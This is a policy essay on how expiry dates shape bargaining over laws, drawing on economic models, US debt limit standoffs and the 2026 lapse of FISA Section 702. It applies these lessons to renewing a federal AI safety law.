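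An expiry date affects what a law is worth to the people lobbying for it. Gersen starts with the discounted sum of a law's yearly benefits. If a law is worth *v* a year, and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, a permanent law is worth 10*v* and a three-year law that will never be renewed is worth 2.71*v*. With a 90 per cent chance of renewal every three years, the temporary law is worth about 7.9*v*. A sceptic who accepts an audit law because it is temporary therefore gains much less from the expiry date if everyone expects Congress to keep renewing the law. Oh (2015), in *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation*, likewise treats expectations about renewal as at least as important as renewal itself.

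Gersen favours temporary law for newly recognized risks, because legislators' first judgments about them are likely to be wrong. His argument assumes that legislators learn something before the deadline and use it. In his case study, the terrorism insurance law, the results were mixed, and many of the benefits he had hoped for did not appear. Congress first passed the law for a three-year term, considered several versions of a renewal, and in 2005 extended it with a higher threshold for federal help and a new expiry date. Kysar (2011) goes further and disputes that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

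#### The case for a default that lasts

Economists have built models in which permanent programmes leave both parties better off. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget in every period, indefinitely, between a public good that both value and private benefits for each. Under one rule, funding for the public good drops to zero if they fail to agree. Under the other, it continues at the last agreed level. The second rule produces more spending on the public good. Both parties also expect to do better under it if they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are not too far apart.

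The reason is that lasting funding is a kind of insurance. A party that knows it may soon lose power can use it to protect the public good against a later government. If funding resets to zero instead, the next government can spend what it likes on the public good and offer its opponents almost nothing else, because refusing would leave them with even less.

Duffy and Kim (2023) tested this on 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, in *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*. In each round, one member of a pair proposed how to split 100 points between a group account, which benefited both, and two private accounts. The other could accept or refuse. After each round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending. If it continued, the two had a 40 per cent chance of swapping roles. In the version with no lasting default, a refusal cut the group account to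 a single point. Theory predicted that proposers in this version would put 40 or 25 points into the group account, depending on how much they valued that account, although 65 would have been best for the pair.

The students put more into the group account than theory predicted under the resetting default, and they put in even more when the last agreement carried over. Even then they fell somewhat short of the best total, because responders wanted some private points before they would agree. Proposers seem to be able to extract less from people who can only say yes or no than the agenda-setter model implies.

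The 2014 model assumes that each party's preferences stay fixed, which is a limit that matters for AI. The parties never need to revise a programme, so the main argument for expiry dates never comes up. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lets preferences change over time. It assumes that the parties know in advance how their preferences will change, that both must agree to any change in spending, and that the proposer is chosen at random.

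They identify a danger on each side. A default of zero creates political risk, meaning the outcome depends on who happens to hold power. In the audit example, renewal produces either 8 or 4. If each side's loss is the square of the distance, as in many of their examples, a permanent law at 6 gives each side a loss of 4, while an even chance of 8 or 4 gives each an average loss of 8. Each side would then want an expiry date only if it thought its chance of writing the renewal was above three quarters, and they cannot both be right about that.

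A permanent law carries the opposite danger, gridlock. Suppose new evidence about AI moves supporters from 8 to 9 and sceptics from 4 to 5. Both now want stricter audits than before, but the law stays at 6 because sceptics still reject any increase. If the evidence were stronger and moved sceptics to 7, both sides would want more than 6 and could tighten the law without a deadline. In this model, an expiry date helps with new evidence only when the evidence has changed minds but not enough for both sides to agree on a stricter law. Real legislators may also be too busy to pass a change that everyone wants, and a deadline could help there too.

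Bowen and colleagues found in the 2016 paper that well-chosen sunset provisions can avoid both dangers. Their provisions, however, are added to a permanent base. A law might set audits at 7 for three years and at 5 afterwards. If each level falls between what the two sides will want at the time, no later government can get agreement to change it. The legislators have then settled future levels in advance instead of forcing a new negotiation.

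This works only if legislators can foresee how their preferences will change. If they cannot, the efficient rule in the paper adjusts to events, just as American unemployment benefits last longer in a recession. AI's course is hard to foresee, so these results offer little support for a law that expires completely after three years.

### Preemption and safety duties

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended federal preemption and the main safety duties at the same time. To see why that matters, suppose that preemption is worth 5 to AI developers and the safety duties cost them 2. Suppose also that the duties are worth 5 to safety advocates, and that preemption costs them 3 because it blocks state laws that they like. The numbers are invented, but the signs match what each group usually says it wants. A renewal then has these values, compared with a lapse:

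| What is about to expire | Value of renewal to developers | Value of renewal to advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption and duties together | 3 | 2 |
| Preemption only | 5 | −3 |
| Duties only | −2 | 5 |

If both parts expire together, both groups want the package renewed. Either group can threaten to block renewal, but doing so would also hurt itself, which limits what it can credibly demand.

If only preemption expires, advocates would benefit from a lapse because they would keep the federal duties and regain the state laws. They would agree to renew preemption only in return for something worth at least 3 to them, such as stricter audits, and developers would give up as much as 5 to avoid the lapse. If only the duties expire, developers would keep preemption and lose their obligations, so advocates would have to offer at least 2 for a renewal and might offer up to 5.

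Giving the two parts different expiry dates also shifts bargaining power. If the duties end in 2029 and preemption in 2031, developers can negotiate over the duties while preemption still protects them. Advocates should therefore want preemption to end before the duties or at the same time, and developers should want it to end after them.

Even if preemption and the duties expire on the same date, Congress could renew preemption without the duties if a majority wanted to and the duties' advocates lacked the votes to stop it. In the Senate, advocates would need 41 senators willing to block preemption unless the duties were renewed with it. With fewer, the shared deadline would protect them much less than the table suggests.

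Bargaining power would also shift as states passed laws. If strong state laws were waiting to take effect, advocates might lose 6 from preemption instead of 3. The whole package would then be worth −1 to them, so they would prefer a lapse. Developers would still want a renewal, perhaps more than before, and would have to offer better federal duties to get one. Advocates in states with no AI law would fear a lapse more, because they would have no state law to rely on. A state legislature could therefore influence a federal renewal by passing a law that it could not yet enforce.

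Developers would also have different interests from one another. Smaller developers would benefit from preemption even though the draft exempted them from risk plans and audits, so they would lose more from a joint lapse, relative to the law's burden on them, than the largest companies would. The largest companies would have a strong reason to lobby for CAISI if its statute expired while they still had to hire auditors licensed by CAISI.

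### Where the model goes wrong

In the simple agenda-setter model, a harmful lapse never happens because the setter knows exactly what the other side will accept and offers it. But the surveillance law lapsed in June 2026, so the model leaves out something important.

This account leaves out uncertainty about losses. No one knows how much harm a three-month gap in AI audits would do. It might do none, or a developer might release a dangerous model in the second week. Each side also has a reason to pretend that it fears a lapse less than it does. If supporters believe that sceptics would accept 8 when they would accept no more than 7, supporters ask for too much and the law expires. Uncertainty therefore makes lapses more likely and makes it hard to say in advance who has the stronger bargaining position.

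Congress also has many more than two players. Even in Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, which has only three voters, whose consent matters depends on how good the old bridge is, and it is not always the middle voter's. When several groups can block a bill, their demands can add up to more than the renewal is worth. If renewal is worth 6 to supporters and three factions each demand a concession that takes away 3, supporters could accept any two of the demands but not all three. The law then lapses, even though each faction may think its own request is reasonable.

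The setter may also be able to make several proposals in a row. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, with each proposal put to a vote against whatever the earlier votes left in place. In their model, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original default was, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit to her later proposals. The result requires a rich range of possible policies, such as many ways to divide money among districts, so that she can keep finding a new majority for her next step. It does not apply to the audit example, where both sides have to agree and the options lie on a single scale. Where it does apply, control of the agenda matters far more than an expiry date.

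Reputation can strengthen or weaken a faction's threat to block renewal. Romer and Rosenthal modelled a single vote, but a law with a three-year term comes up for renewal repeatedly. Supporters who make concessions to win one renewal show every faction in Congress what they might concede at the next, so they may refuse even a small demand and accept a lapse. If a faction has caused a harmful lapse, its next threat may be more believable, or voters may have blamed it, making another threat too risky.

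## The debt limit as a recurring deadline

The federal debt limit is a legal cap on how much the US government may owe. Congress has had more practice bargaining over it than over almost any expiring law. Congress and presidents have changed the limit more than 100 times since the Second World War, and several changes followed a standoff in which one side threatened to let the deadline pass.

### What the limit restricts

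Congress sets spending and taxes in one group of laws and the government's power to borrow in another. If spending exceeds revenue, the Treasury borrows the difference by selling securities. The debt limit caps the total debt outstanding. Raising it authorizes no new spending, but reaching it can stop the Treasury from borrowing to make payments that Congress has already ordered. According to *Debt Limit* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, these payments include Social Security benefits, military salaries, tax refunds and interest on earlier debt.

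Congress created the debt limit in 1917 to make borrowing easier. Until then, it had to approve each issue of debt in a separate law, according to *Debt Ceiling Q&A* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits. The limit also counts money that the government owes to its own accounts, such as the Social Security trust funds, so Congress could have to raise it even in a year with a balanced budget.

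If the Treasury reaches the debt limit and runs out of cash, it cannot pay existing bills, including those owed to bondholders, whereas in a government shutdown agencies lack permission to take on new spending. Some members of Congress have proposed paying bondholders first and everyone else later. Treasury officials have called this unrealistic, since the government makes more than 80 million payments a month. CBPP's *Hitting the Debt Limit* points out that delaying the other payments would also break the laws that require them.

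### A deadline without a fixed date

When the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can keep paying its bills for a time by spending its cash and using accounting steps known as extraordinary measures. For example, it can stop investing federal employees' retirement contributions in government securities. This lowers the debt that counts toward the limit, so the Treasury can borrow the same amount from the public. It repays the retirement fund with interest once Congress acts. In 2023 these measures lasted 135 days.

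The X-date is the day the Treasury runs out of both cash and extraordinary measures. It depends on tax receipts, interest rates and the timing of large payments, so forecasts differ. In early 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected an X-date in August or September, while the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, gave a range from mid-July to early October, according to CRFB's *Debt Ceiling Needs to be Raised in Advance of X Date*. Bloomberg Government's *Debt Limit Deadline Is Projected to Hit Between July and October* (2025) reported the think tank's warning that "no one—not even the Treasury secretary" could know the exact day.

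The debt limit fits Schelling's slope better than a sunset clause does, because negotiators do not know exactly when the government would default. A Treasury secretary also has good reason to announce an early date, since an unexpected default would be far worse than a false alarm. Members of Congress know this, and some discount the warning.

### Three standoffs

Between 2011 and 2025, the debt reached the limit thirteen times without Congress having first raised or suspended it. The standoffs of 2011, 2013 and 2023 all set a Republican House against a Democratic president and Senate, but they ended very differently.

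In 2011 President Obama first asked for an increase in the debt limit with no conditions, and the House voted it down in May. Speaker John Boehner demanded spending cuts larger than the increase. The Budget Control Act, which Obama signed on 2 August, came close to meeting that demand. It included $917 billion of savings over ten years, mostly from caps on the part of the budget that Congress sets annually, and allowed a first increase of about $900 billion. A special committee then had to find at least $1.2 trillion more in savings, or automatic cuts would begin in 2013. The committee failed and the cuts began. Obama did not get the tax increases he had wanted. Republicans got a vote on a balanced budget amendment to the Constitution, but the amendment did not pass.

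In 2013 House Republicans used the debt limit and the annual funding deadline to try to stop or delay Obama's health care law. Obama refused to negotiate over the limit. The government partly shut down for 16 days, and he signed a deal on 17 October, the day the Treasury had said its extraordinary measures would run out. The deal suspended the limit until February 2014 and set up budget talks. The health care law survived with one small change, a requirement that officials certify they were checking subsidy recipients' incomes. Boehner had reportedly told colleagues that he would not allow a default, and if the White House believed this, it had little reason to offer more.

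The 2023 demands were broader. In April the House passed a bill that would have cut deficits by about $4.8 trillion over ten years in return for roughly one more year of borrowing. President Biden, who had also begun by refusing to negotiate, signed the Fiscal Responsibility Act on 3 June. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would save about $1.5 trillion, mainly through two years of spending caps. CRFB thought informal side agreements would reduce the savings to nearer $1 trillion. Republicans dropped their demand to repeal clean-energy tax credits, and the Act suspended the limit until January 2025.

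The House nearly blocked the 2023 deal at the procedural stage. Twenty-nine Republicans voted against the rule for debate, and it passed only because 52 Democrats voted for it. By then the Treasury had less than $50 billion in cash, compared with about $800 billion normally.

| Standoff | Treasury's deadline | Date of the deal | Days of acute market concern | Extra borrowing cost in the first year (2024 dollars) |
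|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2 August | 2 August | 27 | $26–27 million |
| 2013 | 17 October | 17 October | 23 | $23–30 million |
| 2023 | 5 June | 3 June | 59 | $43–89 million |

### What the standoffs cost

The cost estimates in the table come from GAO's 2026 study, which used bond prices to detect fear of default. Two Treasury bills that mature a few days apart normally offer almost the same yield. As an X-date approached, investors demanded a higher yield to hold the bill that matured just after it. GAO dated the start of acute concern to when this gap opened and stayed open. It then estimated how much extra interest the Treasury paid on securities it sold during that period.

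The new estimate for 2011 is far below an older, much better-known one. GAO's *Debt Limit* (2012) estimated that the delay raised borrowing costs by about $1.3 billion in that fiscal year alone. GAO warns against comparing the two figures directly, but says its newer method ties the costs to the standoff with more confidence. The new figure is probably the better guide to how much the last weeks of bargaining added to borrowing costs. It may still be too low, because the method counts only one year of interest, leaves out securities for which GAO found no suitable benchmark, and tends by design to understate the effect.

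GAO's total for the standoffs it could measure between 2011 and 2023 is $107 million to $161 million. *The U.S. will hit its debt limit sooner than expected* (Ma, 2026) puts the government's net interest bill in fiscal 2026 at about $2.9 billion a day, so even the higher total equals less than an hour and a half of interest.

Some costs of debt limit standoffs do not show up in Treasury auctions. During the 2013 standoff, investors systematically avoided securities that matured near the deadline, which GAO described in 2015 as unprecedented. Some later became impossible to trade quickly. One money market fund told GAO that in 2023 dealers would take certain securities only "by appointment", after a buyer had been found. Banks and funds now keep written plans for a default. Major participants in the overnight loan market permanently refuse to accept as collateral any Treasury securities that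 mature the next day, so holding those securities costs more even outside a standoff.

The cost of the downgrades is harder to estimate. Standard & Poor's cut the US credit rating from AAA to AA+ on 5 August 2011, three days after the deal, citing the brinkmanship and agreed savings that it considered too small. Treasury yields fell in the following days because frightened investors still regarded US debt as the safest investment. Fitch, another rating agency, put the United States on watch for a downgrade in 2013 but did not downgrade it then. It did so in August 2023, two months after that year's deal, citing repeated standoffs over the limit along with rising deficits and debt. Moody's, the last of the three main agencies to give the United States its top rating, downgraded it in May 2025, but its reasons were deficits and interest costs. The standoffs therefore contributed to two downgrades,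 and nobody can say how much either downgrade would have cost by itself.

A near miss does little harm that voters notice, so members of Congress face few consequences for pushing a negotiation to the last day. But Moody's Analytics estimated in 2023 that an actual default could shrink the economy by 4 per cent and destroy nearly 6 million jobs. Most of the case against the limit is that each standoff carries a small chance of that loss, and the risk adds up over repeated standoffs.

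### The 2025 increase and the next deadline

In December 2024 Congress rejected a stopgap funding bill that would have suspended the limit for two years, according to the Concord Coalition's *The Debt Limit Needs Reform*. A month later Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and could act alone. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. Reconciliation can raise the limit by a dollar amount but cannot suspend it, so the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 4 July 2025, which the Senate passed by one vote, raised the limit by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion.

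Democrats had no chance to demand anything. The increase also did nothing to restrain borrowing, since the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calculated that the law containing it would add $4.1 trillion to the debt, including interest.

The debt has nearly reached the limit. Debt subject to the limit stood at $40.62 trillion on 1 December 2026 and had grown by about $8 billion a day over the previous month (Pringle, 2026, *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown*). On 18 November, the Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that the debt would reach the limit in February or March 2027. It expects extraordinary measures to last another six to nine months, with an X-date in October (Rainey, 2026, *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*). Bank of America's analysts forecast an X-date in November but saw a risk that the Treasury would come "uncomfortably close" as early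 as August, when Congress is usually in recess.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so in 2027 a Republican president will need a Democratic Congress to raise the debt limit. *With Nine Days Until Deadline, Jeffries Says Shutdown Can Be Avoided* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, plans to begin the new Congress by trying to reverse cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and restore health insurance tax credits. Wall Street analysts expect similar demands in return for a higher limit.

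Roll Call's *Cramer calls for debt limit action in lame-duck session* (2026) reported that President Trump wanted Congress to raise the debt limit before the end of 2026. But John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in November that Republicans probably lacked the votes to pass an increase alone in either chamber, according to Political Wire's *Thune Punts the Debt Ceiling to the Democrats* (2026). Republicans could attach an increase to a funding bill, but that would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats would be giving up leverage weeks before they could use it.

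The two parties might instead abolish the limit. Trump has called for this, and Brendan Boyle, a House Democrat from Pennsylvania, sees a chance for bipartisan repeal, according to Popli's *How Democrats Could Work With Trump to Eliminate the Debt Ceiling* (2026).

### Has the limit restrained spending?

Defenders of the limit say it makes Congress look at the debt. In *Preparing for the Debt Limit* (2024), fiscal conservatives Dickerson and Beach argue that the limit has historically helped create the political conditions for deficit reduction. The National Taxpayers Union's *How Congress Should Respond to the Debt Limit* calls the limit an "important inflection point" and warns that abolishing it could alarm financial markets.

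Most of the major deficit agreements since 1980 came with an increase in the debt limit, which gives some support to the view that the deadline helps produce them. CRFB, which is sympathetic to using the deadline this way, nevertheless finds that "causality has moved in both directions", because Congress sometimes added an increase to a deficit deal it was already making. In 1990, for example, Congress passed six temporary increases to keep the government solvent while negotiators finished a budget agreement. The limit may have kept them negotiating, but they were not bargaining over whether to raise it.

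The 2011 case is better evidence because Obama had asked for an increase without conditions, and the law he signed matched the Republicans' formula almost dollar for dollar. Republicans had won about $38 billion in cuts that April by threatening a government shutdown, so they might have obtained some of the caps without the debt limit, but it is hard to believe they would have obtained all of them.

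But later debt limit deadlines became occasions to loosen the caps. Congress raised them in 2015, 2018 and 2019, each time in a law that also suspended the debt limit. CRFB estimated that the 2018 law would add $418 billion to the debt over ten years and the 2019 law $1.7 trillion. Together that is about as much as the 2011 law was supposed to save, although the estimates cover different years and the 2019 figure assumes that spending would stay at the higher level.

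The debt limit's effect in each case depended on who held power and what they wanted. House majorities concerned about spending used it to win cuts in 2011 and 2023. Bipartisan majorities used it to increase spending in 2018 and 2019, and Republicans combined an increase in the limit with a large tax cut in 2025. An AI renewal deadline would probably work the same way.

### What carries over to AI law

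The debt limit differs from a sunset clause because no law expires when it binds. The spending laws remain in force, but the Treasury loses the means to obey them. The nearest equivalent in AI legislation would be the accidental ban on new systems that could arise under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

Some lessons about bargaining apply to AI legislation. The 2013 standoff shows that members of Congress will use a deadline to attack an unrelated law, and that they may get almost nothing if the other side doubts they would carry out the threat. As the change of roles in 2027 shows, anyone who puts an end date in an AI law to gain leverage later may find their opponents in control of Congress when the date arrives.

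An AI renewal would also be harder to pass than a debt limit increase in one respect, because it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A united majority can raise the debt limit through reconciliation without any votes from the other party, as Republicans did in 2025. Reconciliation rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and that would exclude most safety duties, such as requirements for audits or incident reports.

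The larger difference is that a default would hurt pensioners, soldiers, banks and bondholders within days, and they would all know the cause. That is why Congress has ended every standoff in time, and why 52 Democrats were willing to rescue a Republican procedural vote. If oversight of AI models lapsed, nobody would go unpaid, there might be no visible harm for months, and some developers would save money on audits they had never wanted. If federal preemption expired at the same time, those developers would have a reason to want a renewal, but most voters would still not notice the lapse.

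A lapsed AI law would do less harm than a default on the debt, which weakens arguments both for and against expiry dates. In the agenda-setter model, the concessions needed to secure a renewal grow with the harm from failure, so a faction threatening to block an AI law's renewal could probably not extract anything like the concessions of 2011. Critics who use the debt limit to predict huge concessions are stretching the comparison. But Congress would also be more likely to let an AI law lapse, because it would have less of the fear of disaster that has always produced a last-minute deal on the debt.

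Congress would also have less warning. During a debt standoff, the gap between the yields on two Treasury bills gives legislators a daily measure of how worried investors are. No market price shows the danger of leaving AI models untested, and the first clear signal might be a serious incident. The damage could also be harder to repair. After a standoff, the Treasury restores the retirement funds with interest. But if a developer published a dangerous model's weights during a lapse, anyone with those files could run the model, and Congress could not recall the copies by renewing the law.

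## The surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026

Congress has ended every debt limit standoff before a default, but it did not renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) before it expired on 12 June 2026, and had not restored it by early December. Lawmakers in both parties considered Section 702 one of the government's most important intelligence tools, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026). An AI safety law would probably have fewer committed defenders than Section 702.

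### What Section 702 permits

Under the original 1978 act, the government needs a separate court order for each person whose communications it wants to monitor inside the United States for intelligence purposes. It has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. Section 702 removed both requirements for foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies.

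Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep about Americans and search what they have collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, must approve these procedures. The agencies then pick the targets themselves, by phone number or email address, and direct phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the messages. Officials estimate that the agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

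The law forbids agencies to target Americans. But if a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Ohio, the agencies collect the cousin's messages in that exchange too. An FBI agent can later search the stored messages for the cousin's name without a warrant.

Critics say these searches get around the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. Officials reply that the agencies have already collected the messages lawfully, and that a warrant requirement could force them to ignore signs of a threat. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, said that agents usually run such searches early in an investigation, before they could show a judge probable cause. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal district court ruled in February 2025 that the government generally needs a warrant for these searches. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents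 had acted in good faith.

### Renewals from 2008 to 2024

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration began collecting international communications without going to the surveillance court. Once the programme became public in 2005, the administration asked the court to approve it. The court did so in January 2007, but in May it insisted on judging each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the 180-day law that Section 702 later replaced.

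| Law | New end date | Stopgap beforehand | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 | December 2012 | 15 days for the earlier temporary law, which then lapsed | Created Section 702 |
| Renewal of December 2012 | December 2017 | None | None of substance |
| Renewal of January 2018 | December 2023 | About three weeks | Rules for searches, and a court order for some FBI criminal cases |
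| Renewal of April 2024 | April 2026 | Nearly four months | Tighter FBI rules, and some wider powers |

The 2012 renewal shows that a deadline does not produce reform by itself. The Senate voted down a proposal from some senators to estimate how many Americans' communications the agencies were collecting. President Obama signed a five-year renewal a day before the power was due to expire. Less than six months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that showed how the agencies used the power.

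Reformers got more at the next renewal, in 2018, when legislators and voters knew far more about the programme. The new law required written procedures for searches. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading some results of searches about Americans in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. And it restricted "abouts" collection, in which agencies gather messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one.

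By the next deadline, the public also knew that FBI analysts had made improper searches. Some concerned the Capitol riot of January 2021 and the racial justice protests of 2020, and others concerned state and federal politicians, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

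Congress tightened the FBI's internal rules instead. Agents now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and must write down the facts that justify it. Only the deputy director can approve a search for a politician or a news organization. The law also banned most searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime, and ended abouts collection. Only the ban on abouts collection has no exception for emergencies.

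The 2024 renewal also gave the government new powers. It widened the range of companies that must help with collection, added international drug trafficking to the subjects that agencies may gather intelligence on, and allowed agencies to use the data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States. Both critics and defenders of the programme could use the deadline to seek changes, so the law restrained the programme in some ways and strengthened it in others.

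### How much did renewal restrain the FBI?

FBI searches for information about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 94 per cent. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, regards the 2024 renewal as a success. Himes (2026) said Congress had made 56 reforms in that law and had since seen "zero evidence of intentional abuse".

But the FBI had already reduced its searches before the law passed. The number fell from almost 3 million in 2021, when it was high partly because of a single hacking investigation, to 57,094 in 2023. More than half of the fall between 2022 and 2025 came before the year of the renewal. Starting in 2021, the bureau changed its systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data, and it required lawyers to approve large batches of searches.

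Congress then wrote much of this into law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, and two other organizations complained in 2024 that the reforms "codify the unacceptable status quo", according to EPIC's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling to Kill FISA*. If they were right, the text of the law explains little of the decline, though it did make the FBI's rules harder for a later director to abandon.

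The deadline may still have improved the FBI's conduct before Congress voted. The bureau knew that the power would expire at the end of 2023 and that it would have to defend its record to Congress. The surveillance court was also pressing the bureau and could refuse to approve the next yearly certification, so nobody can say how the bureau would have behaved under a permanent law with the same court review.

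The further fall to 5,518 searches in 2024 is easier to connect to the renewal, which took effect that April. In 2025 the number rose by about a third, although the next deadline was months away. This does not fit well with the idea that an approaching deadline makes the FBI cautious. The figures count all searches about Americans, so they do not show how many were improper.

### April to June 2026

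President Trump urged Congress to "KILL FISA" in 2024. In February 2026 he asked for a renewal with no changes (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Demand for Clean US Spy Law Renewal Splits Top Lawmakers*, 2026). Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, had told Bloomberg Government that he wanted a warrant requirement (*Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants*, 2025). Himes predicted in November 2025 that House Democrats would be less inclined to support a renewal than they had been in 2024 (The Record, *Democratic support for surveillance powers will be 'heavier lift' next time*, 2025).

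Congress could not agree by 20 April and passed a ten-day extension. On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide more written statements about its searches, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill did not require a warrant. Forty-two Democrats voted for it and 22 Republicans voted against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026).

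According to Michigan Public (2026), the bill had no chance in the Senate because Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency, though no such currency existed. Less than a day later, the Senate sent the House a 45-day extension instead.

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has long wanted a warrant requirement, supported that extension in return for help seeking the declassification of a surveillance court opinion from March. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to ask the administration to declassify it, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Their letter asked for publication within 15 days. Wyden had used the deadline to obtain this formal request, but he could not make the administration comply, and the court's order was still unpublished in early December.

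The extension moved the deadline to 12 June. Before then, Trump chose Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte had no known national security experience and had used his housing post to help start mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump saw as adversaries. Democrats refused to support another extension until Trump withdrew him.

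The demand was more relevant to surveillance than the digital currency ban was. The director helps write the yearly certification, so a Democrat could support the programme and still object to putting Pulte in charge of it. But only the president could meet this demand, so the people who wrote the renewal could not satisfy it by changing the bill.

On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against moving forward with a renewal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC* (2026). Seven Republicans voted no, including Mike Lee of Utah, who argued that the law needed a warrant requirement first.

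House leaders then tried a three-week extension, to 2 July. On 11 June the House rejected it by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans joining nearly every Democrat, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse* (2026). The leaders had suspended the rules, so it needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 278 of 416. If all 19 Republicans had switched sides, the extension would have had 217 votes, a simple majority but still 61 too few. The House then recessed until 23 June.

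Trump made a partial concession that week by nominating Jay Clayton for the permanent post. Himes welcomed the choice, but said that if it had come a week earlier, "lots of pain might have been avoided", according to CT Mirror. The House had gone home when Section 702 expired on the night of 12 June. Congress had missed the 2024 deadline by less than an hour, so this was the power's first real lapse.

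The Senate later confirmed Clayton, but Congress did not restore the law. In July Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and two other Democrats said they would not support a renewal with Clayton in charge (Silverio, 2026, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*). Some Democrats kept their objection after the president had replaced the man they objected to, whereas in simple accounts of hostage-taking, a faction lets the renewal through once it gets what it asked for. The Democrats could wait because the surveillance had not stopped.

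### Why collection continued

The transition clause Congress wrote in 2008 keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" issued under Section 702 in effect until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Legislators and congressional aides have said the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The order is secret, but the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

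A surviving court order would be of little use if companies stopped cooperating. According to the Congressional Research Service, the clause keeps existing directives binding, so a company cannot use the law's repeal as a reason to withhold its customers' messages. Companies that obey the directives also keep their protection from lawsuits by those customers. A company can still challenge a directive in the surveillance court, which can still order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

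The court considered a similar question in 2008, after the 180-day law had expired. A company was resisting a directive that the government had issued before the law expired. The court decided that the law's transition clause had preserved both the directive and the court's power to enforce it. An appeals court upheld the outcome without ruling on that point.

The clause preserves the restrictions as well as the power. Congress repealed the whole part of FISA that contains Section 702, but that part still governs the orders that remain in force, and the court still supervises them. So for now the government operates under most of the rules that applied before the lapse.

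When the certification ends, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target unless Congress acts. Every application needs the Attorney General's approval and a sworn statement of the facts. The agencies could not prepare hundreds of thousands of applications, and many current targets would probably not qualify, because the government would have to show that each was a foreign power or an agent of one. Under a narrow exception, the government needs no court order to monitor communications channels that only foreign powers use.

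On 6 June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to work out which intelligence it might lose, look for other ways to collect it and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance. Such an order would have replaced a detailed statute, and Cato fears the same kind of improvisation if AI rules expire.

### A dangerous gap or an exaggerated threat

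After the House vote, Speaker Mike Johnson said he prayed there would be no "serious calamity on our shores" in the coming weeks (The Washington Times, 2026). During the spring stalemate, Himes had raised the possibility of a bomb in Grand Central station while the surveillance power was "dark" (IAPP, *A view from DC*). The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Officials also credit the programme with helping to find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, whom a US drone strike killed in 2022.

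Privacy groups said the threat was exaggerated. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) pointed out that the court had already approved the surveillance through March 2027, so the government could continue it even if the statute expired.

EPIC was right that the June lapse did not end the government's legal authority to collect, and the programme did not stop that night. The 60 per cent figure supports the claim that Section 702 is valuable, but it does not measure what the agencies would lose in a lapse during which collection continued.

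The warnings are more convincing about the following spring. If the certification runs out without a replacement, the agencies will lose a collection method they have used since 2008, and individual orders could replace only part of it. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress that delaying the restoration of Section 702 would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. The public cannot check much of this because the evidence is classified.

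The repeal date came months before any serious damage was likely, as does the day the federal debt reaches its limit. Once members of Congress learn that missing the first date is mostly harmless, they have less reason to reach a deal by then.

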